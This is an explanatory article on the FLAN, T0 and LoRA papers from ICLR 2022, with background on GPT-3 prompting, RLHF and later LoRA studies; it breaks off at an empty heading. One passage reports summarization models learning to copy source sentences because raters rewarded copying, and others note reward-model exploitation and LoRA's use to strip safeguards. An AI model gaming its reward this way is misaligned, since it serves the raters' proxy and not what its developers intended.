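# FLAN, T0 and LoRA: three ICLR 2022 papers on instruction tuning and low-cost fine-tuning

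## Language models and fine-tuning in 2021, and the three papers at ICLR 2022

FLAN, T0 and LoRA are methods for adapting a language model after its initial training. Three research teams published them in 2021 and presented them in April 2022 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major annual machine learning meeting. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from an open research collaboration called BigScience, both use instruction tuning. They train a model on a large mixture of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and test whether it then performs better on kinds of tasks that were not in the mixture. LoRA, from Microsoft, lowers the cost of fine-tuning a large model by leaving the model unchanged and training a small add-on beside it. Instruction tuning and LoRA both address shortcomings of the language models of 2020 and 2021.

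### Base models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model multiplies and adds with to turn input into output. Training sets the weights by running the model on passages from a large collection of text and adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to each token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue most kinds of text fluently. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

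The best-known base model of 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, which has 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with the rest from books and the English Wikipedia. Training treats questions and answers alike, as text to predict.

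Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as news articles paired with good summaries. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The procedure starts from the weights of the base model and looks for new values that make the following sum, taken over all the examples, as large as possible:

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input (the article), y is the wanted output (the summary), and yₜ is the token at position t in y. The goal is to make each token of the wanted output as probable as possible, given the input and the output tokens before it. This is again next-token prediction, but on hand-picked text.

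Before GPT-3, fine-tuning was the standard way to get a language model to do a particular job. Brown and colleagues wrote that it typically required collecting thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. They also worried that a model tuned on such narrow data would pick up accidental regularities in it, and so do better on the benchmark than on the underlying task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) were concerned with the size of the tuned models. Full fine-tuning produces a new model with as many weights as the original, so a company with twenty uses for GPT-3 would have to store and run twenty models of 175 billion weights each.

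### What GPT-3 did with a prompt

With GPT-3, users could avoid all this by putting the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. Brown and colleagues classified prompts by the number of solved examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once, usually between 10 and 100. The model's weights do not change, so whatever it gets from the examples is gone when the next prompt begins.

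How much the examples helped varied a great deal from test to test. These are the percentages of correct answers that Brown and colleagues reported on three sets of factual questions and one set of school science questions:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
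| ARC (Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

Solved examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, bringing it close to the 44.7% of a smaller model specially trained for such questions, but they barely changed its score on the science questions. Where the gain was large, it needs explaining, because nobody had taught the model any new facts between the two tests. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions items, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the FLAN paper, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made a similar guess about zero-shot prompts in general, that without examples a model does badly on prompts whose format differs from that of its training text.

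LAMBADA, one of the tests given to GPT-3, asks for the last word of a passage. A base model cannot tell from the passage alone that the sentence must end after one more word, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% when given only the passage. When the researchers recast the test as filling in a blank and put several completed examples first, the score rose to 86.4%. With only one completed example, it was 72.5%, lower than with none. The examples seem to show what form the answer should take, and one was too few to do so.

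The results also depended on details of the prompt that ought not to matter. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 models classify short reviews as positive or negative, with four solved examples in the prompt, and tried the same examples in every possible order. On a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights, changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. The spread could remain large in bigger models too. They traced this to a bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training text. When they replaced the review with the string "N/A" in a prompt with one negative and one positive example, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They used such empty inputs to estimate the bias and correct the model's output for it, which raised average accuracy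 by up to 30 percentage points without changing the model itself.

Zhao and colleagues varied the examples and their layout. In the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) wrote that the wording of an instruction given without examples also mattered, and they counted this sensitivity among the weaknesses of large models.

Sometimes an instruction failed altogether. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of a successor to GPT-3, included a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The output OpenAI published for GPT-3 is a list of similar requests, to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since the request could be the first line in a list of exercises.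 Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 produces what would fit if the prompt were text on some random webpage.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

To address this, OpenAI trained a family of models called InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method's three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

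1. **Supervised training on demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts. They had made up most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This is ordinary fine-tuning.
2. **A reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst. The researchers then trained a separate model to take a prompt and a response and return a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer.
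3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the weights towards responses with higher scores.

The second step turns rankings into numbers with a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

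P(people prefer A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

In the third step nobody has to read the responses, which is what makes the method affordable, and also what makes it risky. The reward model is dependable only for text that resembles what people have judged. A model under training could drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, guarded against this by subtracting a penalty from each score:

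reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model under training, π₀ is the model after the first step, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as a response becomes more probable under π than it was under π₀.

Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons instead of just collecting more demonstrations because of a defect in imitation. Fine-tuning on human text trains a model to match the wording of the examples, with no way to penalize an invented fact more than an unexpected synonym. People comparing two outputs can make that distinction, and they can also judge outputs they could not have produced themselves.

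That second advantage was the original reason for the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind, used simulated robots and Atari video games rather than text. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Their choices trained a reward model while the system practised earning high scores from it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a scoring rule. The paper cites work from 2011 and 2012 that learned from human preferences on much simpler problems. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the comparisons with human demonstrations, as the later recipe for language models does.

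Training on human preferences moved to text in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, using people's choices of the best of four outputs. 5,000 choices were enough to train it to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The models had learned to produce what the raters rewarded, which was a little different from what the researchers wanted.

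Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries a year later, using Reddit posts, larger models and closer supervision of the raters. They started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries, which completed the three-step sequence. People preferred the output of their model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning.

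RLHF for text therefore worked on at least one narrow task, summarization, nine months before the first of the three ICLR papers appeared. InstructGPT extended it to whatever tasks customers requested. An early version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, had been available to OpenAI's customers since January 2021. Anyone who claims that FLAN, T0 or LoRA led to today's assistants has to account for this separate, older line of work too.

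### The three papers and their reception

LoRA came first, in June 2021. The eight Microsoft researchers who wrote it wanted to adapt a model of GPT-3's size to many uses without retraining it or storing a complete copy for each use. They assumed that people would keep fine-tuning models for particular tasks.

Nine people at Google Research posted FLAN in September. They wanted models to respond better to a plain instruction given without solved examples, and they expected this to make such models accessible to more people. The name stands for "Finetuned Language Net", and they started from a Google base model with 137 billion weights.

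Sanh and colleagues posted T0 on 15 October 2021. The paper has some forty authors from universities and companies in several countries, with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, prominent among them. Many web pages, such as lists of trivia questions with their answers, amount to training data for a task. The team theorized that base models can follow instructions because they learn such tasks while learning to predict those pages. If so, training directly on many tasks should produce the same ability. They hoped to do this with a far smaller model than GPT-3, and to make it less sensitive to the wording of prompts. They described FLAN as concurrent work with a similar research question.

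The deadline for papers at ICLR 2022 was 6 October 2021. ICLR sent out its decisions on 24 January 2022, three days before OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default model for its customers. The conference took place online from 25 to 29 April. According to ICLR (2022), the programme chairs accepted 1,095 of 3,391 submissions, a little under a third. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview*, which counts slightly more submissions, divides the accepted papers into 55 talks, 174 "spotlights" and 866 posters. Wei and colleagues gave a talk on FLAN, Sanh and colleagues received a spotlight for T0, and Hu and colleagues presented LoRA as a poster.

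None of the three won an award at the conference. *Announcing the ICLR 2022 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients* (Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2022) names seven winners and three honorable mentions, chosen partly for their "potential for lasting impact". The committee started with a pool of 58 papers, made up of all 55 talks and three others that senior reviewers had nominated. FLAN was a talk, so it must have been in the pool, but with so few other papers included, the committee probably never considered T0 or LoRA. The ten honored papers cover subjects such as image-generating diffusion models, graph neural networks and privacy, and none is about fine-tuning language models.

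## LoRA, June 2021: adapting a large model by training a small add-on

Even with GPT-3, prompting often worked much worse than fine-tuning. In the MNLI test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would get about a third of the answers right. Hu and colleagues reported that GPT-3 got 40.6% right with six solved examples in the prompt and 89.5% after full fine-tuning.

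### The cost of full fine-tuning

At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes (GB), and a hundred fully fine-tuned versions take up 35 terabytes (TB). Training needs 1.2 TB of memory on graphics processors, because they have to store other numbers along with each weight. One is the gradient, which shows which way and how strongly to adjust the weight. The others are running averages of past gradients, which the usual training algorithm, Adam, uses to set the size of each adjustment.

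Researchers had already tried training only a small number of new weights. One approach, from 2019, inserts small "adapter layers" between the model's existing layers. They involve little arithmetic, but a processor must finish one layer before starting the next, so each added layer causes a delay. When Hu and colleagues ran a version of GPT-2 on one short text at a time, adapter layers made it 21% to 30% slower. With 32 longer texts at once, the slowdown was only 2% to 3%, but a service that answers people as they type often has only one text to process.

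Prefix tuning, from 2021, leaves the model's layers unchanged and trains a set of artificial tokens in the prompt, leaving less room for the user's text. These tokens were also hard to train. GPT-3's accuracy dropped sharply with more than 256 of them, although the extra trained weights should have helped or at least done no harm.

### How LoRA works

GPT-3 internally represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers. Much of its computation consists of multiplying such a vector x by a weight matrix W₀ to get a new vector, h = W₀x. Full fine-tuning changes W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size. LoRA requires ΔW to have low rank.

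The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-1 matrix computes one number, a weighted sum of the input's entries, and multiplies a fixed vector by it, so the output always lies along the same line. A rank-4 matrix computes four such numbers, multiplies each by its own fixed vector, and adds the results. A weight matrix in GPT-3 can have a rank as high as 12,288. Any matrix of rank r is the product BA of two matrices, which are thin when r is small. A has r rows and computes the r numbers, and the r columns of B are the fixed vectors.

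Hu and colleagues had some reason to think a low rank would be enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta had shown in 2020 that language models could still learn new tasks when their weights could change only in a small number of randomly chosen directions.

LoRA freezes W₀ and places A and B beside it, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, which makes the second term zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. A starts with random numbers. If A were zero too, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. The constant α sets the strength of the add-on. Dividing by r keeps the first training steps about the same size at any rank. People can therefore try another rank without searching for a new learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the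 weights.

After training, the user can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W₀. The result is the same size, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the add-on restores the original weights. A server can also keep A and B separate from W₀, which slows it slightly but lets it apply different add-ons to different users' requests in the same batch. People now call such an add-on an adapter, although the term originally meant an extra layer.

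In GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 has 150,994,944 entries. At rank 4, A and B have 4 × 12,288 = 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, about 1/1,500 as many as the full matrix. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the query and value matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. Both belong to the attention mechanism, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Adapting these 192 matrices means training 192 × 98,304 = 18,874,368 weights, about 0.01% of the model.

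An add-on of this size takes up about 35 MB, so storing GPT-3 with a hundred of them takes 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies. Memory use in training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB because the optimizer doesn't have to keep running averages for the frozen weights. Training sped up from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor. The full model still has to be in memory, so LoRA did not make it possible to fine-tune GPT-3 on a home computer. With smaller models, almost anyone who can run one can also fine-tune it using LoRA, including people who want to remove its safeguards.

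### Results on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on MNLI, WikiSQL (turning a question into a database query) and SAMSum (summarizing a chat). The SAMSum score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Method | Trained weights (millions) | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,255.8 | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
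| Adapter layers | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

WikiSQL scores vary by about half a point from run to run, so LoRA and full fine-tuning are tied there. On MNLI, LoRA's lead of two points is far larger than the usual variation of 0.1 points. But adapter layers and training only the bias terms (the constants that layers add to their outputs) also beat full fine-tuning on MNLI, so the full fine-tuning run may have gone badly.

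The rank made little difference to accuracy. With the query and value matrices adapted, accuracy on WikiSQL was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MNLI it stayed between 91.3% and 91.6%. The choice of matrices mattered more, since adapting the query matrices alone gave at most 70.5% on WikiSQL, whatever the rank. Hu and colleagues also compared a rank-8 add-on with a rank-64 one and found that the two shared little beyond their strongest direction. They suspected that the other directions were mostly noise. In one layer they examined closely, the add-on took directions that were present but weak in W₀ and strengthened them by a factor of about 20. This suggests that fine-tuning for these tasks mostly brought out something the model had already learned.

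They did not expect a low rank to work for every task. For example, they wrote, retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a different language from the model's original training text.

### Comparisons with full fine-tuning since 2021

Experiments with larger training sets supported this warning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 instructions with answers in one set of experiments and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. Models trained with LoRA learned less but kept more of their other abilities. Full fine-tuning produced changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA add-on. This shows that fine-tuning does not always produce low-rank changes, and that LoRA works when a low-rank change is good enough.

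*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to find out when that is the case. John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and others at Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models on a set of instructions and a set of worked reasoning problems, at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every case. With a high enough rank, LoRA learned as much per training step as full fine-tuning. At lower ranks it kept up for a while and then slowed down, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

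LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. People often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that it works poorly, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. This may explain some of the earlier disagreement.

It also matters which parts of each layer are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, to keep the method simple and train fewer weights. They left for later work the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-256 add-on to the attention matrices did clearly worse than a rank-128 add-on to the MLP, although both had about 250 million weights. Adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP alone. The version of LoRA that matches full fine-tuning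 therefore differs somewhat from the one Hu and colleagues recommended.

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this result, since its fine-tuning service offers LoRA and not full fine-tuning. A later study from another company, Baseten, found that LoRA did slightly but consistently worse (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*). The study compared the two methods on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 examples from each of four customers. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower error in all 72 matched comparisons. If the methods were equally good, LoRA would have had the lower error in about half of them. But LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3% to 13% of the weights, and few customers would notice the difference.

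LoRA also needs less computation per step. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about N² multiplications per token to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to the layer below and N² to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips the gradient computation for this matrix and adds only about 6Nr multiplications for A and B, so its total is slightly more than two thirds that of full fine-tuning.

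LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke weight matrices down into directions ranked by strength, before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA added strong new ones, which they called intruder dimensions, almost at right angles to all the old ones.

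The intruder dimensions had side effects. Models trained with LoRA on one task usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both did equally well on the task, but at high learning rates they could forget more. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging the add-on into the weights after each, the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. To test whether the intruder dimensions were responsible, they reduced the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama model trained on mathematics to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the task fell by only 0.1%. Keeping a separate add-on for each task in a series seems safer than merging them one after another.

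### LoRA in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab explains LoRA's successes and failures by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the number of trained weights. Earlier research suggested that a network can store about two bits per weight. In supervised training, each token of the target output carries roughly one bit that the model could not already predict. An add-on is too small when the examples contain much more information than it can store. As a very rough rule, the lab advises having at least as many trained weights as output tokens in the examples.

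Reinforcement learning supplies far less information than examples to imitate. To train a model to reason, developers often have it write out solutions to mathematics problems and use a program, rather than the human judgments used in RLHF, to check the final answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it carries at most one bit, however long the solution. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on to all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights, nearly ten times that number. If the 320,000 solutions had been examples to imitate, each 1,000 tokens long, they would have contained about 320 million bits, far more than the add-on could store.

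The experiments supported this estimate. With the best learning rate for each method, rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. On a larger and harder set, a Qwen model learned at almost the same pace with LoRA at various ranks as with full fine-tuning. In both cases, its solutions grew longer as it learned to check its work and backtrack. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result for RLHF, where LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

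Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage capacity directly by training add-ons on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. In a tiny model of 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning, so the assumption of two bits was reasonable. Add-ons to the MLP held about 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on attention, which fits the finding about layers. They then taught a model three-digit addition, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information about the particular examples. It also stored most of the secret numbers planted in the data, while reinforcement learning stored none.

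*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used add-ons far smaller than a rank-1 LoRA. All layers share a few trained numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes to the weights. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Supervised training needed add-ons 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Thirteen numbers cannot hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed larger add-ons.

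In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that rank 1 was not enough when they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve mathematics problems. The model averaged 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32 and 40.5% at rank 1, which was no better than before training. They recommended modified versions of LoRA instead, the best of which scored 46.6%. But they used the same learning rate for all methods, and when they varied it for LoRA they tried only lower rates, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-weight model, the same version beat ordinary LoRA by only 0.2 points. For supervised training, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that nine modified versions and the original scored within 1% to 2% of each other once each had a suitable learning rate.

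A high rank can also cause problems. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on hard mathematics problems. It got 79% right at ranks 1 and 4 and 73% at rank 64, but only 5% at rank 128 and 2% at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse at high ranks. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, so the collapse probably doesn't reflect a fixed limit on rank. The base model also mattered, as two other models of the same size never got above 4% with either LoRA or a more elaborate add-on. These failures are consistent with the information argument, because a model that never finds a correct answer gets no reward to learn from.

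Reinforcement learning also seems to use fewer of the directions that LoRA makes available. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked rank-16 add-ons during training in eight Llama and Qwen models. Under reinforcement learning, the change became concentrated in fewer directions at every learning rate they tried, while under supervised training at moderate rates it began to spread out after about 25 steps. To find the cause, they turned one method into the other step by step. Training on the model's own correct answers still produced the supervised pattern. The pattern switched when they subtracted the average reward for a problem from the reward of each attempt at it, a standard step in this kind of reinforcement learning.

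This helps explain why a low rank can be enough. But concentrated changes alone don't show that training worked, since the changes in Kazakov and Javat's collapsed runs were concentrated too. Kazakov and Javat write that leading laboratories still train all the weights by default in reinforcement learning, though the only laboratory they cite is DeepSeek.

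## FLAN and T0, autumn 2021: training on instructions, and what assistants took from it

FLAN and T0 are about which examples to fine-tune on, while LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune on any set of examples. FLAN and T0 both rewrote existing research datasets as instructions, then fully fine-tuned a base model on the mixture.

### Turning datasets into instructions

Most research datasets for language tasks are tables. In a dataset for natural language inference, the kind of task that MNLI tests, each entry has a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which is 0 for implication, 1 for neither and 2 for contradiction. To turn an entry into an instruction, a program fills the gaps in a prompt template. Sanh and colleagues give this example:

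If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?

A matching template for the answer converts the labels 0, 1 and 2 to "yes", "maybe" and "no". Suppose the premise is "the shop is closed all day on Sundays", the hypothesis is "the shop is open on Sunday evenings" and the label is 2. The model then trains on a slightly awkward question about the shop, with "no" as the target output.

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset so that the model would not depend on one wording. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review when the dataset was made for classifying reviews as positive or negative. The researchers also included a list of permitted answers with every classification question. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which can be enough to make "yes" itself less likely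 than "no".

A model trained on one inference dataset that does well on another may have learned only inference, and nothing about following instructions in general. Both teams therefore grouped their datasets by kind of task and kept whole groups out of training. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any of its clusters, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test. For the inference test, they also left out the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are similar.

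Sanh and colleagues also ended up with 62 datasets and 12 kinds of task, but they trained one main model and tested it on four held-out kinds: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without being taught.

### FLAN's results

FLAN's instruction tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips. It used about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the base model's training collection.

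After instruction tuning, FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. These counts use whichever prompt template did best on a separate set of labelled examples, which an ordinary user does not have. Sanh and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's published scores had the same advantage.

GPT-3 was also trained on different text from FLAN, so FLAN's own base model is a cleaner comparison. Instruction tuning improved that model on most datasets. But on seven tests of common sense and pronouns, most of which amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat it on only three. Wei and colleagues argued that a base model already does this kind of task in its original training, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

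Sanh and colleagues checked this explanation on two benchmarks where both FLAN and T0 had done worse than GPT-3. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when they removed the instructions. Removing them made no substantial difference on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, so the explanation seems right for HellaSwag but incomplete for Winogrande.

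Wei and colleagues also tested what produced the gains. In one experiment, they held out the clusters for inference, factual questions and common sense, and trained on one other cluster, then two, up to seven. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, largest first, so the experiment cannot show which kinds of task helped most.

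Another experiment removed the instructions from training. One model was trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first result is not very surprising, since the model was tested with instructions but was not trained on any. The second is better evidence that training on many tasks is not enough by itself, because Wei and colleagues also tested that model with task and dataset names in place of instructions, as in its training, and it still did worse than FLAN.

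### T0's results

T0 has 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. To get varied prompts, the team built a tool for writing templates and openly invited researchers to contribute. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries did. Their prompts had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but the team encouraged contributors to be inventive. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared. The team released P3 and all the trained models. Google published the code for FLAN's training data but not the model.

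T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. This comparison is stricter than FLAN's in one respect, because T0's score on each dataset is the median over all the dataset's prompts, while GPT-3's comes from a single prompt. To check how much the choice of prompt could matter, Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on the inference dataset RTE with ten different prompts. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt from its own paper, below the published 63.5%, and its median score with the other nine was 53%, hardly better than guessing.

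The T0 paper also tested whether training on more prompts per dataset made the model less sensitive to wording. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reverse a task, for an average of about 8, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. The effect is clear, though the paper's introduction slightly overstates it by calling it consistent.

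As the number of training datasets grew from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median rose each time on all five datasets used for this test, but the spread narrowed on only one of them at the first step and two at the second. Varying the wording of prompts seems to improve robustness more than adding datasets does.

The comparison between T0 and FLAN is less clear. Of six datasets, T0 did better than FLAN on two, about as well on two and worse on two, with less than a tenth as many weights. A version called T0++, trained on all 55 datasets, beat FLAN on three of the six and matched it on two. But T0++'s training included every kind of task originally held out except inference, so its scores on sentence completion and pronouns are not evidence of generalization to new kinds of task.

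### Does instruction tuning help small models?

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned models of five sizes. Tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion weights, but worsened it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning some 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions. Sanh and colleagues' results for T0 contradict this pattern, with gains at both 3 billion and 11 billion weights.

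Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was the base model. T0 started from Google's T5, which has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the output. T5 was trained mainly to fill in words removed from a text, and then, for a shorter period, to predict the next token. FLAN's base model was trained only to predict the next token. The second explanation was that T0's prompts were longer and more imaginative. One is written from the point of view of an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. The difference in prompts might also explain why extra templates had almost no effect on FLAN.

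In October 2022 Google released Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained on a much larger instruction mixture. For *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on sets of 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects that was not in the mixture. Scores kept rising as tasks were added, up to the full set, at every size except the smallest, which has fewer than 100 million weights. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights, 1,800 should have exceeded the capacity of these models, so the capacity explanation is probably wrong, at least for T5.

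Flan-T5's results don't show which of Sanh and colleagues' two explanations is right, because it had both T0's kind of base model and varied prompts. A more informative comparison comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained the same 3-billion-weight T5 on the original FLAN data and, separately, on the P3 data. With no solved examples in the prompt, the FLAN-trained model scored 41.4% on MMLU and the P3-trained model 46.1%, where guessing gives 25%. They did not list the untuned T5's score alongside these, so the size of any gain is unknown, but FLAN's plainer templates evidently did not ruin a small model. This suggests that the base model was the more important difference.

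Still, small models can benefit without T5's design. Developers now routinely instruction-tune next-token models of 7 or 8 billion weights, usually after far more initial training than models had in 2021. It is still unclear why FLAN's 8-billion-weight model got worse.

### OpenAI's comparison with InstructGPT

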